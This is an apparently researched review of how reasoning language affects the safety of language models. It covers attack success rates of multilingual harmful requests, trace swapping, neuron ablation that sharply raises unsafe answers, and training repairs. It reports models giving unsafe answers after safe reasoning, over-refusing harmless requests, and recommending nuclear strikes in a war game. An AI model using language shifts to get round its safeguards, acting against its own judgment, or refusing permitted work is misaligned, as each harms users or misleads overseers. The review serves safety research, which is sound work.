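Many reasoning models, like Sarvam-30B, reason mostly in English whatever the language of the request. If a model reasons in English about both a Thai request and its English original, the language of the trace can't explain why the Thai answer is less safe. The trace could still matter if the Thai request leads to a worse English trace, or if the model doesn't apply the trace's judgment to its Thai answer.

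### Which language models reason in

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, gave six open models 370 mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to reason in. The models usually ignored this instruction on hard questions. The researchers then began each trace with a sentence, written in the chosen language, saying that the model would think in that language. The table shows the results for the two largest models before and after this change.

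| Model and test | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, graduate-level science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, school mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, competition mathematics | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
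| Skywork-OR1 32B, graduate-level science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, school mathematics | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

When the DeepSeek model didn't reason in the requested language, it used English or Chinese instead. When told to reason in French about French competition problems, it used English about 97% of the time. When told to reason in Japanese about Japanese problems, it used Chinese about 80% of the time and Japanese 9%.

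Reasoning in a language other than English lowers accuracy much more for some languages than for others. Tam and colleagues compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the problem on 500 mathematics problems, averaging over four models. On Chinese problems, the models got 87.7% right when they reasoned in English and 85.9% when they reasoned in Chinese. On Swahili problems, they got 57.4% right when they reasoned in English and 25.9% when they reasoned in Swahili.

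The preference for English has persisted in newer models. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that several large open models reasoned almost entirely in English while answering in the user's language. There are exceptions. *x1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models reason in Russian and Chinese about mathematics problems in those languages, whereas *ExpLang* (2026) describes all of Qwen3's original traces as English. Counts by Tam and colleagues support *x1*. The Qwen3 model they tested opened 490 traces on Russian problems with a Russian word and 487 traces on Chinese problems with a Chinese word, but it opened at least 490 traces with "Okay" for problems in each of Spanish, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Telugu.

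Tam and colleagues suggest that the preference comes from reinforcement learning. The reward usually depends on whether the answer is correct, not on the language of the trace, so training favors whichever language the model reasons in best. *ExpLang* observed a similar effect in a model first trained on traces in many languages. That training made the model use English much less, but English became dominant again during reinforcement learning. Developers can resist this drift. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) cites a project that moved a model's reasoning into German, French, Italian and Spanish with little loss of performance.

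### How much answers depend on the trace

A model can write a trace and then not use it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tested for this by swapping traces between languages. The researchers made a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reason about school mathematics problems in the language of each problem, then gave it a trace for the same problem in another language and asked for the answer. The model got 38% of the Telugu problems right with its own Telugu traces and 87% with Chinese traces. On the Chinese problems, its accuracy fell from 87% to 40% with Telugu traces.

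These swaps changed both the content of the trace and its language. To separate the two, the researchers also translated the traces into English before swapping them. Translating the Telugu traces slightly lowered accuracy for problems in ten of the 11 languages, and translating the Swahili traces raised it by three points at most. Since translation helped so little, the Telugu and Swahili traces seem to have failed mainly because their reasoning was bad, although machine translation may have added errors of its own.

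Traces in different languages can differ a great deal in content, even when the question is the same. In an example from *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), an English trace described the Hooke Sea as an ordinary sea, while a Hindi trace described it as a fictional place. Similar traces can also be wrong. On a question about the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, the English and Spanish traces contained the same mistake.

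Another test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* changed a number in the last step of each trace. The table shows how often the model gave the wrong number as its answer.

| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 32B | 12% | 59% | 61% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 70B | 24% | 7% | 56% | 53% | 49% |
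| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 20% |

The two DeepSeek models copied the error more often in Thai, Swahili and Telugu than in English. The paper interprets this as stronger reliance on the trace, but it could also mean that the models were worse at noticing the error in those languages. Qwen3-32B rarely copied the wrong number, but removing the last third of each trace lowered its accuracy in English by 76 points, which shows that it did use its traces.

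The reasoning trace for a mathematics problem normally contains the answer, so the model only has to repeat it. The trace for a harmful request contains at most a judgment, which the model then has to follow while it writes a whole reply. Traces may therefore influence refusals less than they do mathematics answers.

### Forcing the reasoning language on toxic requests

Tam and colleagues also varied the reasoning language on 2,000 English prompts that had triggered OpenAI's moderation filter. They translated the prompts into seven languages and again set the reasoning language through the opening word of each trace. The table shows the average attack success rate for four models: QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both from Alibaba, and two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

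| Language of the prompt | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the prompt's language |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |

On average, the reasoning language made a difference of one point or less in every language except Russian. But in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish, QwQ-32B and Qwen3 were safer when they reasoned in the user's language, and forcing them to reason in English raised the attack success rate by 1 to 3.5 points. In Russian, they were less safe when they reasoned in the user's language.

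With 2,000 prompts and a rate near 10%, a one-point difference could easily be chance, but a 3.5-point difference probably is not. The effect also depended on the model. In Spanish, the four-model average was one point lower with English reasoning, even though the rate rose by at least one point in both QwQ and Qwen3, so it must have fallen by at least three points on average in the two DeepSeek models.

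The opening words are a possible confound, because they differ in meaning as well as language. "Okay" sounds like agreement, while the Japanese and Spanish openings mean "first". An agreeable opening might make a model more willing to help. That would fit the Russian exception, since the Russian opening also means "good" or "okay". But QwQ's Korean opening means "good" too, and Korean reasoning was safer than English. The researchers did not try several openings in one language, so the effect of the wording is unclear.

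Swahili and Telugu had the lowest attack success rates. The models were much worse at mathematics in these languages, so misunderstood prompts could have lowered the rates. The test results do not include deflections or refusals of harmless prompts.

The reasoning language had larger effects on contested decisions, such as the moral verdicts in English and Chinese and the decision to launch a nuclear strike in a war game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Other models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese. The reasoning language may similarly have little effect on a model that firmly refuses a request in English.

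### Replacing each trace with an English one

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly how the trace affects refusals. They replaced Qwen3-8B's and Gemma4-12B's traces in six other languages with the traces the models had written for the English MultiJail requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, replaced trace | Gemma4-12B, own trace | Gemma4-12B, replaced trace |
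|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
| Average | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

The rates in English were 11.75% for Qwen and 4.76% for Gemma. If worse traces caused the gap between languages, using the traces from the English request should have closed most of it. But they closed only about 1% of the average gap in Qwen and 12% in Gemma. The largest change in any language was six of the 315 requests, in Thai.

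The experiment leaves open whether the reasoning language matters. Zhang and colleagues note that models often reason in English about requests in other languages, so many of the swaps probably replaced one English trace with another. They tested whether the trace for the English request had safer content. To test the effect of language, researchers would have to give the model the same trace in two languages, as the mathematics study did with translated traces.

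The average could also hide changes in opposite directions. If the new traces made ten unsafe answers safe and ten safe answers unsafe, the rate would stay the same even though twenty answers had changed. A count of the changed answers would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the rates.

Still, the results show that the trace alone does not determine whether the answer is safe. Given the same traces, the model answered 11.75% of the English requests unsafely and 27.94% of the Nepali ones. So for at least 16% of the requests, a trace that led to a safe answer in English led to an unsafe one in Nepali. Either the language of the request or the language of the answer must have made the difference. The experiment doesn't show which, because the model could still see the Nepali request while it wrote its Nepali answer.

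### Safe traces followed by unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues also counted unsafe answers that followed safe traces on MultiJail and AdvBench-X, another multilingual set of harmful requests. The table shows these mismatches as a share of all requests.

| Language | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | Gemma4-12B, MultiJail | Gemma4-12B, AdvBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24% | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
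| Chinese | 2.54% | 0.00% | 3.17% | 0.38% |
| Korean | 3.81% | 3.81% | 5.40% | 1.35% |
| Thai | 2.86% | 2.54% | 4.44% | 0.38% |
| Afrikaans | 4.76% | 4.44% | 6.03% | 1.35% |
| Bengali | 5.71% | 8.89% | 6.67% | 1.73% |
| Nepali | 6.67% | 13.97% | 3.81% | 0.77% |

These mismatches are frequent enough to account for most of the average gap on MultiJail. In Qwen, they rose by 4.15 points from English to the average of the other six languages, while unsafe answers overall rose by 4.34 points. In Gemma, the increases were 3.02 and 3.65 points.

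The match is much worse in individual languages. From English to Nepali, Qwen's rate of unsafe answers rose by 15.9 percentage points, but its rate of mismatches rose by only 6.4. In Chinese, mismatches rose by 2.3 points even though unsafe answers became less common. Mismatches also do not explain most of Qwen's unsafe answers, since about 73% of those in the six languages followed a trace that the judge had not classed as safe. For Gemma, the figure was about 42%.

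A "safe" label on a trace also may not mean that the model recognized the danger. Zhang and colleagues instructed the judge they used in training to count text as safe if it refuses or contains no unsafe content. If the model missed the danger and planned a helpful reply in general terms, its trace could still meet that definition. If the judge applied the same definition here, then in some of the mismatches the model may have had no safety judgment to carry over into its answer.

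### Attention and neurons between the trace and the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how much a model uses its trace. As a model writes each token of an answer, its attention mechanism combines information from the earlier text, including the request, the trace and the answer so far. The researchers calculated how much of the result came from the trace:

r = (size of the trace's contribution)² ÷ (size of the total contribution)².

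The "think gap score" is the average of r in English minus its average in the other language, with both averages taken over all the answer's tokens and the later half of the model's layers. A positive score means the trace contributes less to the answer in the other language than in English. Suppose the total contribution has size 10 in both languages, and the trace's contribution has size 4 in English and 3 in Nepali. Then r is 0.16 in English and 0.09 in Nepali, and the score is 0.07.

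Languages with a higher score generally had a higher attack success rate, though not always. Qwen had its highest score and highest rate in Nepali, and Gemma had both in Bengali. This is a correlation across a handful of languages, and the higher success rate could be what raises the score. A refusal may depend on the trace more than a long harmful answer does, so a model that refuses less often would get a higher score for that reason alone. Comparing scores across languages for refusals only would help rule this out.

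The paper includes a proof that links a positive score to less safe answers, but the proof relies on three strong assumptions: the trace's contribution always pushes towards safety, this contribution is weaker outside English, and everything else affects safety equally in both languages. The third assumption rules out differences in how the model reads the request as a cause of the gap. The proof therefore shows only that weak use of the trace could cause the gap.

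An experiment that disabled neurons gives stronger evidence. The researchers ran 700 harmful requests in seven languages with reasoning on and off. In each layer, they selected the neurons that ranked in the top 3% for influence on the answer when the model reasoned, but not when it answered directly. They then disabled these neurons and, for comparison, the same number of random neurons. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the seven languages.

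| Model and test | All neurons active | Random neurons disabled | Selected neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | 10.27% | 10.66% | 16.32% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.46% | 15.87% | 31.07% |
| Gemma4-12B, AdvBench-X | 2.30% | 3.43% | 40.52% |
| Gemma4-12B, MultiJail | 7.89% | 9.43% | 51.79% |

The selected neurons clearly matter for safety. Disabling them also raised the think gap score, which fits the idea that they carry information from the trace to the answer. But the researchers chose neurons with unusually strong influence on answers, so disabling them should do more damage than disabling random ones, whatever their role. A better comparison would disable other neurons that have as much influence when the model answers without a trace. The averages also include English, so they do not show that these neurons explain the gap between languages.

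### What the training repair shows

Zhang and colleagues changed only the selected neurons when they trained the models to make the trace and the answer agree. On MultiJail, Qwen's rate of unsafe answers in Swahili, which was not in the training set, fell from 62.86% to 1.27%. Gemma improved less in languages outside the training set. In Javanese, its rate fell from 10.79% to 8.57%.

Training random neurons with the same reward had almost the same effect on safety, but it made the models refuse far more harmless requests.

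| Model and neurons trained | Unsafe answers, MultiJail | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 15.46% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 1.90% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, selected | 1.63% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-12B, none | 7.89% | 4.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, random | 1.86% | 46.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, selected | 1.72% | 4.8% |

The choice of neurons therefore affects over-refusal. However, the harmless requests came from XSTest, an English test, so over-refusal in Nepali or Swahili could have gone unnoticed.

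In English, training did more than stop Qwen from giving unsafe answers after safe traces. Only 0.24% of English requests had drawn that combination before training, yet unsafe answers fell from 11.75% to 0.63%. Most of those answers had followed traces that were not safe either, and the reward gives full marks to a pair that is consistently unsafe. Training must therefore have changed the traces as well, or made the model more cautious about harmful requests generally, possibly because refusing in both the trace and the answer is an easy way to be consistent.

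### Whether the model decides before it reasons

Replacing the trace would also change little if the model had mostly decided whether to refuse by the time it finished reading the request. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for such early decisions in four open models, including Qwen3-8B. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations at the first token of the trace, and it predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations. Refusal became predictable from them only near the end of the prompt.

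A prediction does not prove that the decision is final, because the trace might be the means by which the model reaches it. The researchers therefore cut each trace after 20% of its length and sampled eight final answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as

4q(1 − q),

where q is the share of refusals. This is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. The average was below 0.2, which is about the value for a 95% to 5% split. The remaining 80% of the trace rarely changed the outcome.

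Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards helping. The researchers cut traces before and after these switches and compared how often the model refused. For 71–92% of switches, they found no significant difference. The switches that did make a difference nearly always moved the answer in the same direction as the text.

Turning reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Where reasoning changed the outcome, three of the models mostly became more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious. Reasoning did not make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

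The opening of a trace can still make a model considerably more cautious in general, even if the rest of the trace seldom changes its decision. When Ri and colleagues placed a short safety reminder at the start of the trace, Olmo-3-7B's attack success rate fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 21.2% to 49.1%. In Qwen3-8B, the same reminder lowered the attack success rate from 86.9% to 68.2% and raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts from 6.0% to 13.5%.

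Ri and colleagues used English prompts and did not test whether the decision to help or refuse comes equally early in other languages. If it does, that could also explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Qwen3-8B's decision to help may have been fixed while it processed the Nepali request, too early for a borrowed English trace to change the answer. The results would then reflect how the model processes the request rather than how it uses the trace. Researchers could check this by predicting refusals from the first token in Nepali, then testing whether the swapped traces changed the answers to requests where the prediction was uncertain.

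The best evidence on timing outside English comes from Sarvam-30B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* found that when this model answered requests in Indian languages, its activations pointed towards English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by about the middle of the network. This early signal was not enough to make the model refuse, since strengthening it worked only when the researchers continued to do so as the model wrote. They strengthened it throughout the trace and the answer, so the result does not show which of the two needed the intervention.
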